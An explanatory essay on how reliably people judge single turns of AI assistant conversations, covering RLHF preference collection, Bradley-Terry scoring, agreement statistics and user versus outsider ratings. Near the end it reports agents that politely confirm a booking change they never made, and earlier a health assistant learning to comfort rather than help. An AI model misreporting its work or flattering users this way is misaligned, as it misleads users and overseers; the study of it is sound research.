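# Can people reliably judge single turns of a conversation?

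## What does it mean to judge one turn, and what would make the judgment reliable?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers also train the models on people's comparisons or ratings of their answers, which shifts them toward the kinds of answers people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Developers now also use other methods, such as automatic checks of mathematics and ratings from other models. But according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

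Most of that data consists of judgments on single turns. A turn is one message in a conversation, but here it means one reply by the assistant. Users usually want their problem solved, not just a reply, and they have to live with the solution. It is hard to settle whether someone looking at one reply can tell what will serve the user, partly because "judging a turn" can mean several different things.

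### One conversation and its labels

Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and the landlord has kept the deposit. The tenant asks an assistant to write something that will make the landlord pay. The assistant produces two possible replies. One asks where the flat is and whether the contract sets a deadline for returning the deposit. The other is a finished, well-written letter that cites a thirty-day deadline the assistant has guessed. The tenant picks the question and answers it. The assistant then writes a furious letter threatening court and a public complaint. The tenant loves it, asks how to send it, and gets sensible advice about registered post. The money arrives two weeks later. Four months later, the tenant needs a reference for a new flat, and the old landlord refuses to write one.

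The tenant, or an outsider reading the log, could rate each reply from one to five, perhaps giving the question a 3, the letter a 5 and the postal advice a 4. Each rating is a turn-level label, and so is the tenant's choice of the question over the ready-made letter, which needs no scale. A whole-conversation label is one rating for the complete exchange, presumably a 5 if given that day, or a choice between this conversation and another complete one. An outcome label records what happened afterwards, such as whether the deposit was returned or whether the tenant, asked months later, thinks the letter was a good idea.

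Researchers often collect several of these at once. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message, saw up to four replies from different models, and placed each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100, which the rater couldn't see. The highest-scoring model then carried on the conversation, offering two replies at each later turn for the person to rate. At the end, participants wrote down what had been good, bad or missing in the conversation as a whole. Ratings of this kind carry more information than choices, since ratings can be turned into a ranking but not the other way round. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating is also a more demanding task and produces noisier answers.

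The questions also change with the unit being judged. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), workers scored single replies on eight specific qualities and then on overall quality. They scored entire dialogues on a separate list of ten, which included consistency. Some faults, such as a contradiction between the second reply and the sixth, exist only across multiple turns. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that a conversation's quality is more than the sum of its parts.

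### Three questions inside one rating

Suppose a rater gives the furious letter a 5. The rater could mean that the letter is good in itself, because it is clear, accurate, and what the tenant asked for. The rater could also mean that it helps achieve the conversation's goal of recovering the deposit, or that the tenant will be glad of it later. In the invented case, the letter meets the first two standards but fails the third badly, and a reader can't tell from the 5 alone which standard the rater used.

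The three judgments also require different knowledge. A rater deciding whether a reply is good in itself needs the reply, the conversation so far, and perhaps some expertise. Deciding whether it helps reach the goal requires predicting messages that nobody has written yet, and deciding whether the user will be glad requires predicting part of the user's life. People probably don't do all three equally well, and evidence that they do one well is weak evidence about the others.

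Clarifying questions are the clearest example of a reply that looks poor on its own but still helps. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) consider requests that different people mean differently, such as a question about "football". Asking which sport the user means looks like a delay next to a confident, complete answer about one sport, and its benefit shows only after the user has answered and the assistant has replied again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that assistants often guess because raters rank candidate replies without seeing what follows, and tend to prefer a complete but presumptuous answer. They propose that raters answer the clarifying question and read the assistant's next reply before judging which first reply was better. The argument is convincing, but the experiments used simulated users, so they don't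 show how well human raters would make this delayed judgment.

A response that pleases a user now may not help them later. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a health assistant that learns to produce what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. They offer this as a warning and do not measure how often it happens.

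Instructions to raters seldom separate the three questions. Smith and colleagues asked raters at every turn, "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?", so raters had to predict how the conversation would go while judging a single turn. Other teams ask raters to choose the more "helpful" reply and let them decide what that means. Even in mathematics, where developers collect labels on each step of a solution, Lambert notes that a label shows whether the step is correct, but not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path.

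### How developers collect the choices

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a first-hand account of the standard procedure. Paid crowdworkers opened a conversation with a model and asked for help with any task that could be done in text. At each model turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, then wrote the next message in response to it. This happened about four times per conversation. In a separate collection, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply, so those conversations gradually got worse, while the helpful ones improved.

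Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest as plain wins and losses, so a mild preference weighed the same as an emphatic one in training. The conversation also continues only from the chosen reply, so the rater never sees what the other reply would have led to. In the tenant's case, nobody would find out what would have happened after the letter with the guessed deadline. This is awkward if the label is supposed to reflect which reply helps more.

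Other teams vary the design. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's chat model, annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two replies from different versions of the model. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), about the chatbot Sparrow, raters picked the best of up to five continuations. The researchers then paired the winner with each loser, so one choice among four replies became three comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three to five people independently compared two candidates for the last assistant turn, with the earlier conversation as background. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used preference datasets consist mainly of one-turn exchanges and of longer conversations that differ only in their final turn. Comparing two long conversations in full takes an annotator far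 more time.

The chosen answer is also often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert points out. Even when both replies are wrong, one of them is still chosen.

### From choices to scores

No developer can ask a person about every reply that a model produces during training. The developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the human choices to give any reply a score, and they use its scores to train the assistant. Choices become scores through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that people have long used to rank sports teams. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

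P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice. If A leads by one point, raters should pick it about 73% of the time, and by two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the choices that people really made as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every reply changes nothing. The score has no built-in zero above which a reply counts as good.

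Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that every reply has one true score in its context, and that each rater perceives that score with a personal error and picks whichever reply seems better. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's two errors follows the same bell-like curve, the logistic distribution, for all prompts and replies. Under these assumptions, all disagreement between people comes from those errors.

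That is a strong assumption about people. Ghafouri and colleagues describe some raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, some who take it to mean emotionally supportive, and some who want something they can act on. If half the raters choose a reply because it is informative and half reject it because it is cold, the formula can represent the even split only as two replies of equal value. The score doesn't show that the raters fall into two groups with clear and opposite views.

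Preference datasets also contain very little data per reply, usually a single comparison. By contrast, Sun and colleagues count over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models in a public arena where chatbots compete for votes, an average of more than 26,000 matches per model. The reward model has to generalise from similar replies, so one rater's random error may average out across thousands of examples, but a habit that raters share will not.

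The formula still has some use. When Bai and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on helpfulness choices, the gap between two replies' scores predicted very closely how often raters would prefer the higher-scoring one. But predicting raters' choices accurately doesn't show that those choices were right.

### Reliable and still wrong

In measurement theory, reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a judgment measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is what users want.

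The same person can judge the same turn inconsistently. Some participants in the PRISM conversations rated an identical exchange more than once, and Ghafouri and colleagues searched these repeated ratings for contradictions. One person had scored the same greeting, with the same friendly offer of help in reply, at 10, 50 and 100. Averaging those scores makes no sense, because the person most likely had no opinion about the greeting. This is an extreme example from cases the researchers selected for inconsistency, and they accept that raters probably hold stable preferences where one reply is plainly better than the other.

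Agreement does not prove validity. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity and add that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem. They told their workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that led nowhere. Raters who never click on links could all agree that such a reply looks well sourced, and adding more raters like them would not correct the mistake.

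A single rater can be consistently wrong. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give steady answers from week to week. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that no consistency check will catch this problem, because the rater is measuring something real that the researchers did not ask about.

Validity also depends on the purpose. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) states that a measure that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so researchers have to check it again each time they move it. Suppose ten raters all prefer the letter with the guessed deadline to the question about where the flat is. Their preference may be a valid measure of which reply reads better but could be useless for predicting which one gets the deposit back, even though the raters agree just as much in both cases.

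### Agreement beyond luck

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, flatters raters, because two people who answered at random would agree some of the time too. Researchers correct for this with a coefficient, most often Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than luck would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

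Say two raters each read 100 replies and each call 80 of them good. They give the same verdict on 74.

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Rater A: bad | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters' 74% agreement is only six percentage points higher than chance would produce. If both assigned their 80 "goods" and 20 "bads" at random, they would both say "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the replies and "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total agreement of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.19. It is this low because the raters seldom agree on which replies are bad. The bottom row of verdicts shows that rater B agreed with only 7 of rater A's 20 "bads", when chance would have given 4. These two raters would therefore not be a reliable way to catch bad replies.

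If each rater had called half the replies good, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% agreement would give a much higher kappa of 0.48. That is still below 0.67, a threshold many researchers in computational linguistics have used, though they have never settled what level is good enough. Fleiss's version of kappa handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure calculated from disagreement instead of agreement, can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller conflict than a 1 against a 5.

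Kappa can be misleading when the data are lopsided. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators checked 400 situations. On one question they agreed 97.75% of the time, but chance alone predicted 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. On whether a stored preference applied to the situation, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. Nearly all their answers to the first question were the same, so they had almost no chance to show that they could tell a good item from a bad one. On such data, neither a low kappa nor a high percentage of agreement shows whether raters are reliable.

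As assistants improve, raters will call more of their replies good, which raises the agreement expected by chance. When raters instead choose between two replies shown in random order, chance agreement stays near 50%. But these choices may get harder as the replies improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted human choices less accurately when both replies scored highly, which they put down partly to the difficulty of telling two good answers apart.

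Developers also remove disagreement before training begins, which makes the remaining labels look more consistent. *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept, for each item, the three annotations that agreed most with one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using three annotators per pair and discarding any pair with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. Some of the discarded pairs will have been labeled carelessly, but others will contain replies about which thoughtful people differ. A reward model that never sees those pairs doesn't learn where its raters were unsure.

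## How often do two people agree about the same turn?

Two people who judge the same reply agree more often than chance would predict, but sometimes not by much. One of the lower figures comes from ConTurE, a set of 119 written conversations between people and chatbots from around 2020. For *What is wrong with you?* (2022), Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to mark each chatbot turn as one they disliked, somewhat liked or liked, considering how relevant and interesting it was. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.31.

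Two other datasets from the same period show much higher agreement. FED, the dataset behind *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, contains 84 conversations with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku and 40 between humans. Five crowdworkers rated three replies from each. Their agreement, measured as a rank correlation (1 if raters put the replies in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated), ranged from 0.52 on whether a reply was understandable to 0.82 on overall impression. The six raters in *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) were dialogue researchers, who discussed a trial round before the real one. Three of them scored each reply. The average correlation between two raters' scores for overall quality was 0.72 for one collection of conversations and 0.66 for another.

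*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) lists agreement figures for six datasets of rated replies. ConTurE's is the lowest, at about 0.3, and two exceed 0.7. The list mixes different statistics, so ConTurE's low figure doesn't show that its raters were careless. FED's statistic, for example, gives higher values than a correlation between two raters, because its creators compared each rating with the average rating for that reply, and averages are less noisy than individual ratings. If any two raters correlate at 0.31, one rater will correlate at about 0.45 with the average of four others. If the average includes the rater's own score, the figure rises to 0.67, and even five people rating at random would get 0.45. (The text of the FED paper includes the rater's own score in the average, but a table caption leaves it out.)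 FED's creators also deleted the rating furthest from the mean if it was more than half a standard deviation away. When five ratings differ at all, the furthest one is always more than half a standard deviation from the mean, so this rule deleted a rating from every item on which people disagreed.

### Choices between two replies

Developers mostly ask people to choose between replies and publish the percentage of cases in which two people picked the same one. Bai and colleagues compared their crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic's own researchers and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. They had selected the workers for their writing, expecting good writers to be good judges, and never filtered them by agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, 63% is a kappa of only 0.26.

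OpenAI found higher agreement the same year. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its InstructGPT paper, it hired about 40 contractors and gave them a screening test. These contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77% of the time. Expertise doesn't guarantee higher agreement. In an earlier study of summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement approached 80% on 300 pairs of replies, even though raters could also call a tie.

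NVIDIA's HelpSteer series has much higher kappas, and its documentation explains how they got so high. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had at least three of its roughly 1,000 annotators rate each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities. It reports for each stage of the work a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between raters more than small ones.

| Quality | First collection | After clearer guidelines and vetting | After removing disputed items |
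|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

As part of the vetting, the team removed annotators who often disagreed with others and, when an item had more than three ratings, kept only the three closest to each other. The team then dropped about 10% of the items because raters were still more than two points apart on helpfulness. By the end, the team had removed about half of all annotations.

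Keeping only the ratings that lie closest together raises agreement even when people rate at random. If five people each mark a random point on a line and only the three marks closest together are kept, the weighted kappa of those three is about 0.83. *HelpSteer2* averaged only 3.4 raters per item, so most items had no spare ratings to discard, and this selection can't explain all of the improvement. Still, 0.465 is a better guide than 0.791 to how closely two raters agree before any ratings are discarded.

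Agreement figures for the later releases need the same caution. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators said which of two replies was better and by how much, and their kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after filtering. The figure for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 0.890, was also calculated after filtering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, converted the individual HelpSteer2 ratings into preferences, including ratings of items that NVIDIA had thrown out, and found a kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, a public dataset with four raters per pair, kappa was 0.268.

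### Figures from current assistants

Assistants have improved enormously since ConTurE, but there's no sign that people now agree about them. Figures from 2026 cover almost the whole scale.

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced EYT-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model scores other models' conversations turn by turn. To check it, five people scored 59 turns by nine assistants, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, from one to five. Alpha was 0.78 for empathy, 0.68 for how well the reply suited the user's persona, and 0.66 for how human it sounded. These would be good results for such subjective qualities if the raters had not been able to see the model judge's score for each turn. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the raters. If all five moved their scores towards the model's, alpha would rise even though their judgments were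 no better.

Other teams got similar values without that problem. For *MP-Bench* (2026), three people judged whether a voice agent had behaved appropriately in a group discussion, and alpha on 280 items was 0.745. For *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), annotators marked whether specific behaviours were present in conversations with AI companions, and the median alpha was 0.76. Alpha was lowest for compulsive return to the chatbot, at 0.531, perhaps because annotators had to guess about the user's life outside the transcript.

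Raters of conversational recommender systems, which suggest things like films, agreed less. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), alpha averaged 0.436 across the qualities they rated, compared with 0.327 for an older dataset. The lowest figure, an alpha of 0.069, comes from *Useless but Safe?* (2026), in which annotators judged whether 421 user turns sounded natural. The majority called 82% of the turns natural, but one annotator called only 12% natural and another called all of them natural.

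At the other extreme, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, based on nine people rating 300 replies. No other team found agreement close to this, so it would be unwise to plan a study that depends on it.

### Why the figures differ so much

Agreement depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. An overall preference requires each rater to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people weigh them differently.

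People agree most about a turn when they can judge it against a rule. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, annotators agreed closely on whether the assistant had used the right honorifics and on how it handled harmful questions. They agreed less on whether it had clarified or followed up properly, since several responses could be partly acceptable. Labels meant to show whether a reply helps the conversation reach its goal are likely to be less reliable too, because they depend on similar judgments, such as whether to ask the tenant a question or write the letter straight away.

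But making a question narrower doesn't always increase agreement. Mehri and Eskenazi's raters agreed more about overall quality than about most specific qualities. On whether a reply was understandable, their correlation fell to 0.30 in one of the two collections, where the ratings varied little because nearly all the replies were understandable. Overall quality varied far more, because the replies included both weak machine output and replies that people had written for the test. In the summary study, the researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs, which compared a machine-written summary with a human one, and on about 65% of the hardest, where both summaries came from the same model. So a developer comparing two drafts from one good assistant should expect less agreement than a researcher comparing a good chatbot with a bad one, even if the raters are equally careful.

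Training probably helps, though researchers seldom change only the training. Crowdworkers for *InterMT* (2025) rated single turns on four qualities before assessing the full conversation and giving a preference, and this structure raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, kappa was 0.81 among the raters with the most subject training and 0.68 among crowdworkers, but the crowdworkers also had a more subjective task. At every stage, kappa was about 0.05 higher for single-turn items than for multi-turn conversations, possibly because raters of a longer conversation can also disagree about when the problem began.

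The rating scale also affects agreement. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, gave 50 conversations to four groups of 40 crowdworkers, who each judged the replies in a different way. One group used a six-point scale. Another used magnitude estimation, in which raters gave each machine reply a number from 0 to 999 relative to a human-written reply set at 100. A third group did the same with a reference value set by a formula, and the fourth ranked the replies from best to worst. Consistency was highest with the fixed reference of 100, at 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence, compared with 0.75 and 0.83 on the six-point scale. Raters who had never evaluated a chatbot before agreed more than those who had.

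On the six-point scale, readability and coherence scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10, but with the fixed reference the correlation was 0.79. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that raters relied on the reference number for both questions. If so, the method made people more consistent partly because they stopped distinguishing the two qualities.

Switching from ratings to choices by itself seems to improve agreement only a little. Agreement among NVIDIA's annotators started at 0.465 when they rated helpfulness and at 0.489 when they compared the same kind of replies directly. Choices do pick up finer differences. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But groups of annotators use the options differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one vendor's annotators mostly said that a reply was clearly better,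 while another vendor's annotators hedged. The two vendors also handled different kinds of prompts, so differences in training may not fully explain this.

How ties are counted can change the agreement rate more than any of this. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas instead of chat replies, two human judges gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time. Counting every case where they didn't contradict each other as agreement raises the rate to 90%, because one judge often called a tie when the other had a preference. A summary could report either number as "human agreement".

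### Error or taste?

More raters and better instructions can reduce error, but they can't remove real differences in what people like. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not.

The study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues is the best evidence that raters disagree because their tastes differ. They found raters on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. They then read samples of these disputes and sorted the causes into ten categories. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one dispute, raters chose between a 356-word and a 53-word reply to someone asking whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace.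 Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of disputes, and errors in the replies in only 14% of those in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Yet ordinary reward models gave the winning reply about as large a lead on disputed pairs as on pairs where everyone agreed.

This shows that the raters could reasonably have differed, but it doesn't quite show that they differed for those reasons. The researchers inferred the causes from the replies, where they could see a sevenfold difference in length but not whether a rater had skimmed both answers. The three researchers who labeled the same disputes also agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas just under 0.6.

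If people disagreed mainly because their tastes differ, each person should still agree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but 68% is no better than the agreement between different contractors in the InstructGPT study. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one reply "much better".

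Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in the PRISM ratings. They collected 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by one person, and in 20% of the pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time, which would suggest an unstable preference rather than carelessness.

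Discussion can increase agreement. The researchers in the summary study agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Presumably some changed their minds because a colleague pointed out something they had missed, though colleagues also give in to each other.

There is good evidence that people disagree both because their tastes differ and because of slips and passing moods, but there is no good estimate of how much each contributes. To get one, researchers would need to have several people judge the same pairs twice. Disagreements caused by stable differences in taste would recur, while most of those caused by slips or passing moods would not. Until someone does this at scale, it seems wrong to assume that every dissenting vote is a mistake, or that every one reflects a value an assistant should respect.

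### How many raters would be enough?

If disagreement is random error, averaging several raters reduces it, and a formula from early psychological testing, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of the improvement. Let r be the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that raters have in common. The rest, 1 − r, is individual error. Averaging k raters leaves the common part alone and divides the error by k, so the reliability of the average is

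R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If we use ConTurE's alpha of 0.31 as r, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.93 / 1.62, or about 0.57. With eight raters the reliability is 0.78, and it takes nine to reach 0.80. Using nine raters for each of ConTurE's 1,066 rated turns would require about 9,600 judgments instead of 3,200.

The formula also helps interpret other studies' agreement figures. In the study where nine people rated 300 replies, the overall figure of 0.996 describes the average of all nine raters. Santhanam and Shaikh's coefficients probably describe group averages too. On the six-point scale, their coefficient for coherence was 0.83 for all 40 raters, higher than for the slower 15 (0.74) or the faster 25 (0.66), as expected if the coefficient grows with group size. If so, the formula gives a single person a reliability of only about 0.11 on that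 scale and about 0.22 with the fixed reference.

Extra raters help in practice. In the summary study, using the majority choice of three labelers instead of one labeler's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

All this assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so that knowing one person's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Ghafouri and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In a dataset where people scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if unreliable raters do tend to err in one direction, including them shifts the average that way.

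Averaging more raters also doesn't remove a bias they share, which the formula counts as signal. Suppose that, of the 0.31 in ConTurE, only 0.21 reflected the quality of the replies and 0.10 came from a shared preference for long ones regardless of quality. Nine raters would still reach a reliability of 0.80, but quality would explain only 54% of the variation in their average score. With a thousand raters, reliability would be almost perfect, but quality would explain only 68%.

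## Whose judgment counts: the user's, an outside rater's, or one read from the user's next message?

Adding more outside raters makes their average more stable, but the user may still have wanted something else. Most studies of agreement use third-party ratings, made by people who only read the conversation, rather than first-party ratings, made by someone who took part in it. Crowdworkers who chat with a model and choose between its replies fall in between. They take part, but many of them are probably inventing a task, and someone who invents a dispute with a landlord can't judge the advice by whether it gets a deposit back.

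Another source of labels is the user's next message, where users often react to a reply, for example by thanking the assistant or asking the same thing again. Software can turn these reactions into labels at almost no cost.

### The same conversation from inside and outside

Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, compared users' and annotators' ratings of spoken conversations with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. For 687 of these conversations, an in-house annotator later read the transcript, marked each reply as acceptable or not, and rated the whole conversation. The average of the reply marks tracked the annotators' overall ratings reasonably well, but not the users' ratings.

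Ghazarian and colleagues (2022) reported that the turn marks had a correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' ratings and 0.16 with the users' own. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for, so the turn marks accounted for 25% of the variation in the annotators' ratings and less than 3% of the variation in the users' own.

Their main explanation is that someone who is speaking can't scroll back and may have forgotten the third reply by the end of the conversation, while an annotator can reread it. The annotators also saw only a transcript, so they missed tone of voice.

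Part of the gap may exist simply because the same person marked the turns and rated the conversation. The 0.50 therefore partly measures how consistent each annotator is. A fairer test would take the turn marks from one annotator and the overall rating from another.

But 0.16 is low, and forgetting probably doesn't fully explain it. Software scored how positive or negative each user message in the same turns sounded, using both the words and the voice, and the average of those scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings. So the conversations contained clues to what users thought that the annotators' marks missed. The chatbot was much weaker than current assistants, with most of its replies coming from a version of GPT-2. Forgetting should also matter less for people who type, because they can reread what they were told.

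### One score for everybody

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides much more detailed data on typed conversations. The researchers asked 115 Chinese speakers to follow their own real needs while planning meals, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill. The users scored every reply after the conversation ended, when they had already seen what followed it, from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied, with no obviously better reply possible). The researchers then tested how well automatic judges could predict the scores of 6,474 replies to 90 of these users.

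The generic judges used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, which was given the task, the conversation and the reply but no information about the user. Across five sets of instructions, the correlation between the judges' scores and the users' scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.21.

Another judge received a memory of the user, which was a summary the model wrote after reading conversations that the same person had rated on other kinds of task. The summary covered what raised a reply from a 3 to a 4 and from a 4 to a 5 for this person, how strictly they rated, and what format they liked. The judge then scored the new replies, and a final step adjusted its scores to match the spread of the user's earlier ratings. The correlation rose to 0.36.

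The table also shows how well each method found the replies that users had scored 3 or lower. The measure, F1, is high only if a method finds most of these replies and raises few false alarms.

| Method | Correlation with users' scores | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Generic judge, basic instructions | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Generic judge, detailed rubric | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Copying the user's score for a similar earlier turn | 0.33 | 0.24 |
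| Judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Copying an old score predicts the new one almost as well as the judge with a memory does. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing how generous a user is. It helps to split a user's score into four parts:

score = quality + generosity + taste + error

A user's rating of a reply combines quality, generosity, taste and error. Quality is how good users in general would find the reply, and generosity is how high this user tends to score everything. Taste is how much more or less this user likes the reply than others do, after allowing for generosity. Error covers slips and moods. A rating meant to hold for everybody can capture only quality.

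The figures don't show that the judge with a memory learned anyone's taste. Suppose copying old scores captured only how generously each user scores, the best generic judge captured only quality, and the two were unrelated. Combining them would then give a correlation of √(0.33² + 0.21²), or about 0.39, which is already higher than the 0.36 for the judge with a memory. Subtracting each user's average score before calculating the correlation would help separate taste from generosity. Wang and colleagues define a measure of this kind, but their headline figures don't subtract the averages.

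When developers collect labels by having one user compare two replies, that user's generosity raises or lowers both scores equally, so it cancels out and only differences in quality, taste and error remain. A general judge may therefore be more useful for choosing between two replies than you would expect from a correlation of 0.2.

Personal differences don't explain the whole shortfall. If a share r of the variation in users' scores is stable and the rest is random error, even a perfect judge can't achieve a correlation above √r, which is 0.71 when half the variation is random. The judge was also weak, since switching from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. Users gave 84% of all replies a 4 or 5, which left little dissatisfaction to predict. Human outsiders might have done better than any of these judges, but the comparison didn't include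 them.

Wang and colleagues then used the judge with a memory as a benchmark, called PersTurnBench. Seven current models wrote new replies at 300 points in the old conversations, and the judge predicted how satisfied each user would have been, though no user read any of the replies. Average predictions ranged from 4.43 for MiniMax M2.7 to 4.81 for Kimi K2.6. The researchers recommend the benchmark for screening models before a study with real people, which seems about as much as a correlation of 0.36 can support.

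### What users know and what outsiders know

The tenant knows whether only the money matters or whether staying on good terms with the landlord matters too, but an outsider has to guess. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and said which system the user would find more satisfying, or that they were about the same. They agreed on only 47.4% of the pairs (kappa 0.189), so at least one of them misjudged the user in more than half.

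Outsiders can also miss that a conversation failed. *GAUGE* (2026) reports on customer-service conversations in which a program played the customer. A panel of three people judged 40 of these conversations satisfactory, but a check that didn't rely on a language model showed that the task had failed in 23 of them. The failure rate stayed between 56% and 61% whichever rater the researchers left out, so no single careless rater caused the result. The task failed about as often across all the conversations, so a "satisfied" verdict was almost no help in telling whether the agent had done its job. An agent can politely confirm that it has changed a booking when it has not, and a reader of the transcript may never find out. A real customer would find out, but perhaps only after filling in a satisfaction survey.

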